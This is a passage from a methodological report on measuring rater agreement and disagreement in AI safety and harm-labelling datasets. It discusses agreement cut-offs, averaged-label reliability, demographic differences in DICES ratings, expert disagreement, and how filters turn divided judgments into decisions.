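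Agreement can be rated "fair" even when raters disagree on more than half the cases. In the data published with these labels, the neurologists gave the same diagnosis to 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients. The kappas were 0.21 and 0.30, which both count as "fair".

According to *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021), journals typically expect a kappa or alpha above 0.6, which is roughly where the range labelled "substantial" agreement begins.

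Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter, and he gave a reason for them. *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, by Reidsma and Carletta, recounts his 1980 observation that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8. This matters to content analysts, who code texts largely to find such correlations. But it doesn't justify using 0.80 for every study, because random error weakens a correlation gradually, and a larger sample can make even a weakened correlation significant. Krippendorff also assumed that the disagreement was random. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a page of the ATLAS.ti software manual, gives his 2019 advice to reject data with an alpha below 0.667 and, in most cases, to accept data with an alpha of 0.800 or higher. The manual recommends stricter criteria if the results could endanger someone's life.

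Two more scales are common for clinical ratings and numerical scores. Domenic Cicchetti published one in 1994, and Koo and Li suggested the other in 2016 for the intraclass correlation. James cites Koo and Li for the custom in medicine and psychometrics of treating only values above 0.75 as strong. Both scales are conventions, and the title of Cicchetti's paper includes the words "rules of thumb". Koo and Li apply their bands to the coefficient's confidence interval as well as the single estimate, a practice worth copying.

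| Scale | Coefficient | Bands | Verdict on 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | Slight to 0.20, fair to 0.40, moderate to 0.60, substantial to 0.80, almost perfect above | Substantial |
| Krippendorff | Alpha | Reject below 0.667, usually accept from 0.800 | Reject |
| Cicchetti | Kappa, intraclass correlation | Poor below 0.40, fair to 0.59, good to 0.74, excellent from 0.75 | Good |
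| Koo and Li | Intraclass correlation | Poor below 0.50, moderate to 0.75, good to 0.90, excellent above | Moderate |

The conflict can change how a study labels its data. Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026), in *Harm is not Universal*, asked five disability experts to label 2,400 AI-generated images for harmful portrayals, such as a blind person wearing a blindfold. In a trial on 100 images, Cohen's kappa was 0.97 for pictures of people with dwarfism and 0.65 for pictures of people who are blind or have low vision. Xu and colleagues called this "substantial to near-perfect agreement" and, because reliability was so high, had a single expert label each image in the full set. Under Krippendorff's rule, they would have had to revise the instructions or add raters for the second group of pictures.

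The sample is too small to show whether the experts' agreement was above or below 0.667. Even if all 100 trial images had shown blind or low-vision people, and harm had been as common as in the full set (32%), the 95% interval for two raters would run from about 0.49 to 0.81. At that prevalence, a kappa of 0.65 also means that two experts disagree on about 15 images in every 100, a rate that is easier to interpret than a verbal label for the kappa.

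### The case against one cut-off for everything

Scores that meet a fixed cut-off can reflect different levels of agreement, depending on how common unsafe responses are. If half of all responses are unsafe and two raters reach a kappa of 0.80, each rater flags 90% of the responses that the other flags. If 2% are unsafe, the same kappa corresponds to only 80%. The choice of formula matters even more, since the same labels can give a kappa of 0.49 and an AC1 of 0.98. Reidsma and Carletta conclude that no single threshold is tenable.

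Wong and colleagues add that the old cut-offs suited projects in which two graduate students applied detailed guidelines to a balanced set of texts. Such projects have become rare. Today, crowdworkers from many countries judge subjective matters, often with classes of very uneven size. For example, agreement on whether online comments are toxic typically lies between 0.2 and 0.4. A cut-off of 0.6 would exclude nearly all such data, even if it was collected carefully.

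They propose comparing a dataset with its own replication instead. A second group of raters labels the same items, and the researchers calculate agreement within each group and between the two. For the latter they use cross-kappa, which pairs every label from one group with every label that the other group gave the same item:

$$\kappa_x = 1 - \frac{d_o}{d_e}$$

Here $d_o$ is the share of these pairs that disagree, and $d_e$ is the share that would disagree if the labels came from items paired at random. Noise within either group lowers cross-kappa, so a normalized version divides it by the two groups' internal agreement, $\text{IRR}_X$ and $\text{IRR}_Y$:

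$$\text{normalized } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{\text{IRR}_X}\sqrt{\text{IRR}_Y}}$$

A normalized value near 1 means that the groups rank the items similarly after accounting for noise. Wong and colleagues applied this measure to four million judgements of facial expressions. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur made the judgements from the same short videos, with the same instructions.

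| Emotion | Cities | Agreement within each city | Agreement between cities | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

No cut-off on ordinary agreement would have revealed the problem with contentment. Agreement in Kuala Lumpur was 0.64, which counts as "substantial", so a team that had recruited only there would have had no reason to suspect that people elsewhere see contentment in different faces. A company that gets all its harm labels from one city could likewise miss differences in how people elsewhere judge harm.

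A dataset can also pass a cut-off because its agreement score is deceptively high. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that this happens if a team picks coders who know each other well, trains them in undocumented ways or lets them settle doubtful cases by consensus. Oversimplified instructions have the same effect. For example, raters would agree almost perfectly on whether a response contains the word "bomb", but their labels would not measure how dangerous the response is.

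### Why keep a cut-off at all

Wong and colleagues observe that some of the most cited datasets in machine learning, including the image collection ImageNet, never came with agreement coefficients, and that weaker measures such as percent agreement have spread instead. They blame the rigid scale for the decline. But without any cut-off, a team can excuse any result by calling the task subjective, and readers can't tell a hard question from careless labelling.

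If a team sets a cut-off for agreement before labelling starts and a trial batch falls short, it has to rewrite the instructions or retrain the raters before it pays for 50,000 more labels. Verbal bands don't force a team to make these changes, because any value above zero counts as at least "slight" agreement. A shared cut-off also makes datasets easier to compare, provided that they use the same coefficient and harm is about equally common in each.

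Replication needs such a floor too. If a second collection reproduces the first perfectly, the normalized value is 1, no matter how noisy both collections are. The value for awe is a respectable 0.69, although two raters from the same city barely agree beyond chance. Averages over many raters may well be meaningful in both cities, but a single rater's "awe" label is mostly noise.

Cut-offs also tend to get lower as researchers pass them on. *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, by Inel, Draws and Aroyo, lists Krippendorff's 1980 book among its sources for treating an alpha close to 0.6 as acceptable, but Krippendorff's limit is higher. A team that uses a cut-off should therefore say whose it is and why it suits the task.

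### The reliability of averaged labels

Individual raters can agree poorly and still produce stable scores together. Inel and colleagues argue that researchers should repeat a data collection and check whether the results hold, and they analysed nine labelling tasks that had several rounds. In five of these, 15 people watched a short news video and picked the people, places or other concepts that were relevant to it. Alpha was only 0.25 to 0.44. Yet between rounds at least three months apart, the share of raters who picked each concept correlated at 0.85 or higher. (Raters could take part in more than one round, which may have raised the correlations a little.)

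Averaging accounts for the difference, because random errors tend to cancel. If $r_1$ is the reliability of one rater's scores, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

$$r_k = \frac{k \, r_1}{1 + (k-1)\, r_1}$$

For 15 raters, the formula turns 0.25 into 0.83 and 0.44 into 0.92. The correlations in the video tasks ran from 0.85 to 0.91, so the formula fits them well.

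Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that when a dataset's users see only average ratings, its creators should report the reliability of those averages, which they call k-rater reliability. To measure it directly, they twice collected new ratings for WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that people score for similarity, with 13 raters per pair each time. Alpha was 0.574 when they compared one rating per pair from each collection and 0.940 when they compared the 13-rater averages. Estimates from the Spearman-Brown formula, using only two ratings per pair, were close to the measured values for every number of raters they averaged.

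The gains are smaller when raters start from very low agreement. In a study of psychiatrists' ratings, the single-rater coefficient was 0.161. With three raters, the formula gives

$$r_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.161}{1 + 2 \times 0.161} = \frac{0.483}{1.322} = 0.365$$

Solving it for $k$ shows how many raters a team needs to reach a target $r_k$:

$$k = \frac{r_k (1 - r_1)}{r_1 (1 - r_k)}$$

For a target of 0.75 this is 15.6, so 16 psychiatrists would have to rate every item.

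| One rater | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.75 | For 0.80 | For 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.161 | 0.37 | 16 | 21 | 47 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 9 | 12 | 27 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.65 | 0.85 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

These figures apply to averages, including the share of raters who chose "unsafe", but not to majority votes, for which Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula. A team that uses majority votes can collect the labels twice and compare the two sets of majority labels. It can also simulate a second collection by resampling the raters it has, which works better when each item has many labels.

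It is also unclear whether the usual cut-offs should apply to averaged ratings, and Wong and Paritosh leave the question open. If they do, a team can pass any cut-off by paying for more raters, without making the instructions clearer. Wong and Paritosh therefore recommend reporting both the single-rater figure, which describes the labelling process, and the k-rater figure, which describes the finished data.

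All of this assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their differences are random. The contentment labels don't meet that assumption. By the formula, an average of ten raters would have a reliability of 0.89 in Mexico City and 0.95 in Kuala Lumpur, but the two cities' averages would be unrelated. If the team pooled the cities, the result would depend on how many raters it hired in each.

Adding raters to a majority vote can make a label more repeatable but more often wrong. Suppose only 40% of raters notice a subtle danger in a response. A single rater will catch it 40% of the time, a majority vote of three raters 35% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 only 21% of the time.

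### How much agreement different uses need

According to the university statistics notes *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment. Risk labels have at least four common uses, and different kinds of error are acceptable in each.

Ranking models requires the least agreement. Suppose one model gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts and another to 15%, and raters mislabel a random 10% of all answers, safe and unsafe alike. Two such raters would have a kappa of only about 0.44. The measured rates would be 18% and 22%, so the order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from five points to four, and the team needs about 2.3 times as many prompts to separate the models with the same confidence. Ranking fails when the errors differ between models. If raters catch 90% of the first model's unsafe answers but only half of the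 second's, because the second words them more politely, the measured rates are 9% and 7.5%, and the more dangerous model looks safer.

The same labels don't give an accurate rate, since they put the first model at 18% when the true rate is 10%. Labeling more prompts wouldn't correct this error. A majority vote of three raters would bring the estimate down to about 12% if their errors were independent, but it can't correct a threshold that all of them share. And if raters have different thresholds, as Wind and colleagues' two radiologists did, the estimated rate depends on who does the labeling. An agreement coefficient can't show that a rate is accurate, so a team also has to estimate how often its raters miss harm and how often they see harm that isn't there.

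When training a filter, the pattern of the label errors matters more than their number. Reidsma and Carletta showed this in a simulation in 2008. They generated 3,000 items with correct labels, added errors to the labels to imitate human coders' mistakes, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items. They then tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the correct labels. When the errors were random, the network performed adequately even when the labels had very low kappa, and it scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones.

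When the simulated coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels had the same bias, so the measured accuracy could be too high. This happened only below a kappa of about 0.55 when the items' features strongly predicted the correct label, but it could happen even above 0.8 when they predicted it weakly. A safety filter can have the same problem. If raters mark every mention of a weapon as unsafe, the filter will learn to block history questions that mention weapons and will still score well on a test that the same raters labelled.

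Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for such patterns by taking only the items on which two raters disagree and testing whether one rater's labels predict the other's. This test cannot work for yes-or-no labels, because when two raters disagree, one rater's label always determines the other's. For these labels, a team has to compare the raters' flagging rates and read the disputed items to see what they have in common.

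Noisy labels also distort the test results of a finished filter. With a kappa of 0.65 and harm in 32% of images, one of Xu and colleagues' experts would get an F1 of about 0.76 when scored against another. Xu and colleagues compare their detectors with other systems that reach an F1 of about 0.9 on more general harms, but even a human expert would probably score below 0.9 on blind and low-vision people's images.

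Decisions about single items need the highest reliability, because errors can't average out as they do across many items. Even at a kappa of 0.80, two raters disagree on one response in ten if half the responses are unsafe. For severity scores, the typical random error in one item's score is the standard deviation of all scores multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - r}$, where $r$ is the reliability. If scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, a reliability of 0.80 leaves a margin of about 18 points either way at 95% confidence, and 0.95 still leaves about 9. A team that must act on individual scores can collect extra ratings for items near the threshold for action, where an error of that size could change the decision.

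## When raters disagree: mistakes or different views of harm

Adding raters evens out accidental differences, but it can't settle a dispute over what counts as harmful. A team therefore has to find out why its raters disagree before deciding how to respond.

### Finding the cause

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) separate three causes of disagreement among raters. Raters may misunderstand the task or carry it out badly. The policy may be unclear. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether someone may quote it for teaching. Or raters may have different views of what is harmful. Even under a clear policy, a fourth cause can be an ambiguous item, such as a sarcastic comment with two plausible readings.

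| Cause | Typical trace in the labels | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Very fast answers, one label throughout | Screening, repeat labelling | Discard and replace the labels |
| Unclear instructions | Each rater is consistent but applies a different rule | Compare raters' rules, ask them | Rewrite the instructions and test again |
| Ambiguous item | Raters who usually agree split on this item | Allow several answers, repeat labelling | Add context or record the ambiguity |
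| Different judgment | Stable differences that survive discussion | Repeat labelling, group comparisons, interviews | Choose a policy or keep the spread |

The rows overlap because unclear wording may hide a conflict of values. To make a vague rule precise, someone has to choose whose view of harm it will follow.

Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to look for. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people to rate the safety of chatbot conversations and later removed 19, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Neither rule penalizes an unpopular opinion about a particular conversation. Screening raters against the researchers' own answers, as in WildGuard, is riskier because it excludes both careless people and people who sincerely disagree about what is harmful.

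Having raters label the same items twice measures how consistent each rater is. If all raters shared one view and differed only through lapses, two people would agree with each other about as often as one person agrees with their own earlier answers. Stable differences between raters make them agree with each other less often than that. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence twice. Alpha averaged 0.44 between a person's first and second labels and about 0.32 between different people, so inconsistency explains only part of their disagreement. Experts agreed more, both with their own earlier labels (0.51) and with each other (about 0.40).

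The gap was clearer in *ToxiFrench* (2025), where one rater relabelled 500 French comments for toxicity and gave the same answer 97–98% of the time. A second rater agreed with the first on about 90%. Such comparisons are approximate because raters may remember their first answers or learn between rounds.

A rater who is stricter in almost every disagreement is probably applying a different threshold, because lapses of attention would make some ratings too strict and others too lenient. This pattern can't show whether the threshold comes from a considered view or from misread instructions.

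Raters can also review their own disagreements. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments in context, raters chose identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked answers that were different but compatible, agreement was at least 72% for every question, so the first figures overstated the conflict. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. Raters read the comment differently but usually accepted the other reading as valid.

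A simpler method is to let people choose more than one label. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) did this for a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. People chose a single label in 83% of the answers, so most of the variation came from people who held clear but different judgments, and less from individuals who were unsure. The proportion may differ for harm labels, but the same design would be easy to use.

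### Keeping the spread instead of the majority

In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that arise because a question is subjective or has several plausible answers. She argued that researchers should keep this variation because it carries information. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) pointed out that the disagreement observed in labels mixes this variation with error.

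The simplest way to preserve disagreement among raters is to store the distribution of their labels. Suppose 100 people rate each of three responses, and more than half call each one unsafe. A majority vote labels all three unsafe, which hides any difference in how many raters chose that label.

| Response | Unsafe | Safe | Unsure | Plurality size | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
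| B | 52 | 48 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| C | 52 | 24 | 24 | 0.52 | 1.03 |

Plurality size is the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. It separates A from the other two but not B from C. Entropy uses the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of raters who chose answer $k$. Entropy is zero when all raters agree and highest when their answers are evenly spread. With three options, the maximum is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Some papers report negentropy, the maximum minus the entropy, so that higher values mean more agreement. Neither measure reflects how far apart the answers are. On a five-point severity scale, an even split between 1 and 5 has the same entropy as an even split between 1 and 2, so severity scores need the variance as well.

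Estimating how opinion is distributed also requires many raters. Three randomly chosen raters will disagree 48% of the time if 80% of people would call a response unsafe, and 74% of the time if 55% would. A two-to-one vote therefore can't show whether a response is mildly contested or divides the public. With 100 raters, the margin of error on the share who call a response unsafe is about ten percentage points.

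### DICES: agreement by demographic group

Much of the later research on disagreement about AI safety builds on the DICES dataset. Its US portion contains 350 conversations of up to five turns, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each of the 104 retained raters judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation, answering 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations. A single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". Just over 60% of the 36,400 overall ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

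Aroyo and colleagues also had a trust-and-safety expert label each conversation and five others verify the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, while the reverse happened on only 4%. Random error is unlikely to be so one-sided, so the experts evidently applied a stricter standard, perhaps because they write the guidelines and recognize violations that the public overlooks.

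To see whether disagreement follows demographic lines, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, compared agreement within a group to agreement between that group and everyone else. They used alpha for the first and its cross-group counterpart for the second, and divided one by the other:

$$\text{group association index} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement with people outside it}}$$

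An index above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

| Raters | Within the group | With everyone else | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latine | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black | 0.193 | 0.181 | 1.06 |
| White | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| Asian | 0.145 | 0.166 | 0.87 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

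Gender alone made no significant difference, but among White raters, men and women showed opposite patterns. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the White men's agreement with one another to their preference for "safe" over "unsafe". They chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often overall. Asian women agreed more with raters outside their group than with each other, so their ratings in this dataset don't support treating them as having a single shared view.

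The table needs careful reading because only nine White men and nine Asian women took part. To test each result, Prabhakaran and colleagues kept the ratings fixed, shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times, and counted how often a random group gave a more extreme value. After a correction for the number of tests, only two of these alpha-based results remained significant: the White men's index and the agreement of Latine women with everyone else.

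How cohesive a group of raters appears also depends on the measure. White raters are tied for the least cohesive racial group by alpha, but Aroyo and colleagues found them significantly more cohesive than the other groups by plurality size and negentropy. Those two measures correct less for an uneven balance of labels, so a group that mostly answers "safe" appears more cohesive.

Even the most cohesive group, Latine women, had an alpha of only 0.238. Most of the disagreement in DICES is therefore within demographic groups, and a team can't capture it by hiring one person from each. Disagreement was more clearly linked to geography in D3, a second dataset in the GRASP analysis, in which 4,309 people in eight world regions rated the offensiveness of social media posts. The index was 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, all significant after correction.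 But alpha within regions was at most 0.143, so people in the same region also disagreed a great deal.

Oesterling and colleagues fitted a small model to each DICES rater's labels to find out what the rater objects to, which group comparisons don't show. Software first marks which concepts occur in a conversation, such as "model: changing the subject". The rater's model then predicts "unsafe" if the conversation contains a combination of concepts linked to that rater's "unsafe" labels, and "safe" otherwise. As a test, they had GPT-4o label the same items twice, once with an instruction to treat weapons as safe and once with an instruction to treat drugs as safe. The fitted models recovered the difference between the instructions from the labels alone.

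Oesterling and colleagues compared each person's rules with rules fitted to the expert labels. They found that some raters had marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions should fix that misunderstanding. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful remark, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question. The policy did not settle those cases. The analysis used all 123 raters, including 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, so the data from the raters they kept may contain fewer misunderstandings. Oesterling and colleagues also acknowledge that the models show what raters disagree on but not why.

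### PluriHarms: which prompts divide people, and which people differ

Most safety datasets contain plenty of clear cases, but Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) focused on contested ones in *PLURIHARMS*. They had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from harmless to plainly harmful, and then selected 150 prompts on varied topics, 84% of them from the middle of the range. One hundred people in the United States rated every prompt on a scale from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a question about trafficking children), and were to use their own values in between.

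Ratings varied most for prompts of medium to fairly high intended harm. One divisive prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. A student, a nurse or a person in danger might send that question, and the prompt doesn't show which one did.

Li, Mire and colleagues then used regression to find out what predicts the ratings.

| Predictors | Share of variance explained |
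|---|---|
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |
| Traits of the rater | 2.3% |
| Traits of the rater and their combinations | 6.9% |

Prompts about child harm, self-harm and crime received higher ratings, and those with features such as psychological or social harm received lower ones. Raters who used social media more often or had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Race, income and religiosity did not predict ratings by themselves. Sexual orientation, political affiliation and race mattered only for certain content, each slightly changing how much weight a rater gave to harm to children.

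The 2.3% reflects how poorly demographic and psychological questionnaires predict people's differences, not how small those differences are. A person's own earlier ratings are better predictors. When GPT-4.1 saw 100 of someone's ratings, it predicted their ratings of the other 50 prompts with an average error of about 20 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 25 points when it saw the group's average ratings instead. An error of 20 points still leaves a lot unexplained. Each person rated each prompt only once, so some of the remaining error is probably inconsistency in people's own ratings that no model could predict.

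Some of the improvement may also come from the way people use a scale, since some raters are harsher than others across the board. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI*, describe this with individual thresholds. Rater $j$ perceives an item $i$ as having severity $R_{ij}$ and moves up to score $k$ when

$$R_{ij} > t_{jk}$$

A high score can thus reflect a strong reaction to the item (a large $R_{ij}$) or a low personal threshold $t_{jk}$. To separate the two, Mishra and colleagues check whether the share of images that rule-following experts call unsafe rises steadily with a demographic group's scores, and whether the group scores those images higher than the rest. A group that uses only part of the scale can still convey severity consistently. But if a group recognizes a harm that the experts' rules leave out, its scores will look inconsistent even though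 they are informative. Mishra and colleagues suggest comparing the group's scores with those of the other crowd raters instead, but those raters may miss the same harm.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general framework. It divides variation in labels into item difficulty, rater bias, situational noise and the fit between a particular rater and a particular item. It allows for either one shared truth or a separate truth for each person, and includes a diagnostic for which assumption suits a task better. Using this diagnostic is better than assuming in advance that all or none of the disagreement is error.

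### Three psychiatrists

People sometimes hope that experts can settle questions on which the public disagrees. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to judge 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practiced together for 90 minutes, then each independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

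| Factor | One rater (intraclass correlation) | Average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Active listening had the highest single-rater coefficient of the eight, and even that counts as "poor" on Cicchetti's scale. The scores differed in a consistent direction. Expert A scored higher than Expert C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%.

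The clearest case is boundaries, which concerns how well a reply explains the limits of an AI system. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. In an interview, C explained that to score high, a reply had to remind users explicitly that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, so averaging a 2 and a 4 to get 3 would represent neither view.

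Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But a constant difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither rater's scores varied. A negative alpha therefore does not show that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders.

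Expert B cared most about whether a reply would lead the person to seek help, and Expert C also stressed cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible clinical approaches. The regular pattern of scores on boundaries supports this conclusion. It is less certain for the other factors, because each psychiatrist rated each reply only once and we don't know how often they would have repeated their own scores. The interviews also took place after the ratings, and Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision.

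The methods section describes 5 as the best score on every factor. On that scale, Expert C's high averages for severity (4.73) and likelihood of harm (4.78) would mean that C saw less danger than the others, but the results section treats them as a sign that C saw more.

The psychiatrists disagreed more on some of the most dangerous topics. Their scores deviated from one another by an average of 0.598 points on replies that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on self-harm, against 0.461 on replies about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most contested topics, but their figure for replies that might reinforce hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.26 points, but it is small on a five-point scale and a less serious finding than the low agreement on every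 topic.

### One written policy or many views

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, in which raters apply one view set out in the guidelines, from descriptive labelling, in which they give their own view, as in a survey. The paper treats both as legitimate aims.

The case for a written policy is strong wherever someone has to enforce rules. Two users who send the same request should receive the same treatment, whoever labeled the training data. Outsiders can read a policy, challenge it and ask for changes, which they can't do with the unstated preferences of a few hundred crowdworkers. A policy also makes quality control possible, because a disagreement means that a rater has misapplied the rules or that the rules have a gap, and a team can correct either. Three careful raters per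 item may also be enough, whereas a survey would need dozens.

Supporters of keeping the spread answer that a single label hides a choice. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES had identifiable objections to replies that the majority considered safe. Training a model on majority labels would leave these objections out. The psychiatrists' averages show that a compromise score may match no competent person's judgment. Developers who store individual answers can also reduce them to a single label later, but they can't recover the answers from the label alone.

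Each approach has drawbacks. Policies leave gaps, and whoever writes them may overlook people with less influence. Descriptive data need many raters from a clearly defined population, and a dissenting answer may be a sincere belief or a mistake. Without a correct answer to check against, an agreement coefficient can indicate how divided the raters are but not whether the labels are good.

Röttger and colleagues think that either aim can produce useful data and that the worst option is to choose neither. Yet many risk datasets are built without choosing one. Raters receive a short definition of harm and fill its gaps with their own opinions, and a majority vote then erases their differences. The resulting labels neither apply one policy consistently nor record the range of raters' views. The WildGuard harm label, with its common-sense clause, comes close to this description.

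### Would better instructions end the disagreement?

To test this, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

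Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, but a short definition removed none. Researchers should therefore check whether raters had more than a paragraph of guidance before blaming low agreement on the subjectivity of harm. The experiment can't show that the 20 people with detailed guidelines had come to share a view of hatred, because they had agreed to apply someone else's.

Guidelines don't always produce good agreement. For *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), six students labelled toxic text after three rounds of training, and alpha for toxicity was still 0.56. For RadSaFE-200, Wind and colleagues gave the second radiologist the same written rules and definitions as the first and describe the rule set as transferable, yet the two agreed poorly on all three safety labels. Perhaps more detailed rules would have helped, but rules for clinical danger have to cover situations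 their writers didn't foresee, and raters then fall back on judgment.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have reconciled the psychiatrists, and warn that prolonged discussion may produce conformity instead of independent judgment. They are probably right that training would not have settled the underlying dispute about boundaries, but it probably could have made the labels more consistent. A one-sentence rule that a reply must identify itself as an AI to score above 2 would probably have brought A's and C's scores much closer together. A would then be applying C's rule while still thinking it too strict. Better instructions can remove disagreement about how to apply a standard, but someone still has to decide which standard to use.

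### A filter still has to decide

A safety filter can't return a distribution to the user. It has to block a response or let it through, so a developer who has kept the spread needs a rule for turning it into a decision. Let $p$ be the share of people who consider a response harmful, $c_m$ the cost of showing it to someone who does, and $c_b$ the cost of withholding it from someone who doesn't. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

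$$p > \frac{c_b}{c_b + c_m}$$

If showing content to someone who objects to it is four times as bad as withholding it from someone who doesn't, the filter should block whenever more than 20% of people object. A majority vote sets the threshold at 50%, which is right only if both errors are equally bad. Few developers would say they are when the content is advice on suicide. Choosing the threshold this way still requires a value judgment, but others can see that judgment and dispute it.

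Oesterling and colleagues suggest a stricter filter that adds each underrepresented group's rules to those of the majority, so that it catches whatever any group finds harmful. This protects minorities from harms that others overlook. But their models can only add reasons to block an answer, so the filter grows stricter with every group. It gives no weight to a minority that considers a blocked answer valuable, such as patients who want frank information about drugs.

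When a delay is acceptable, people can review contested items. *Venire* (2024) describes a system for online communities that predicts which comments moderators would disagree about and sends those to a panel first. On a set of 107,620 comments with five toxicity ratings each, the system predicted disagreement less well than toxicity, so a panel would still miss some divisive cases. Jafari and colleagues likewise recommend human review or more cautious behaviour on topics that divide experts. A chatbot that answers in seconds can rarely wait for a panel, so the usual option is caution. Too much caution can also harm people, for example when a person in distress receives only a disclaimer.

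Another approach is to write several policies. Xu and colleagues worked with disability experts to define six harmful kinds of image for each of two communities and checked the definitions with advocacy organizations. Two general-purpose filters had passed every image in the study's dataset, but under the new guidelines, 32.2% of the images for blind and low-vision people and 37.5% of those for people with dwarfism counted as harmful. This approach turned the disagreement between the general public's standard and a community's standard into two explicit rules that raters could apply. The work is slow because every community needs its own guidelines, which have to change as image generators make new kinds of mistakes.

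Developers could go further and fit a filter to each user, as the PluriHarms predictions suggest. That makes sense for crude jokes or upsetting descriptions, where the user bears most of the harm, but not for instructions that help someone hurt others, because a user may rate a request for them as harmless when other people would bear the harm.

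## Estimating how many labels are wrong

A label is wrong if it differs from the one that careful application of the team's chosen standard would give. No list of correct labels exists, so the team has to compare its labels with an imperfect substitute. The substitute's most troublesome errors are those it shares with the labels being tested, because the comparison can't reveal them.

For yes-or-no labels, two rates describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe items labeled "unsafe", and specificity is the share of truly safe items labeled "safe". A rater who labels everything "unsafe" has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so a team needs both rates.

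### Checking by hand

The most direct check is to have experts relabel a random sample of items and treat their answers as reference labels. Small samples give only a rough estimate. If the experts find 5 wrong labels in 100, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 2% to 11%. The experts should not see the existing labels. They also have to apply the same policy the raters were given, or differences in strictness will look like errors.

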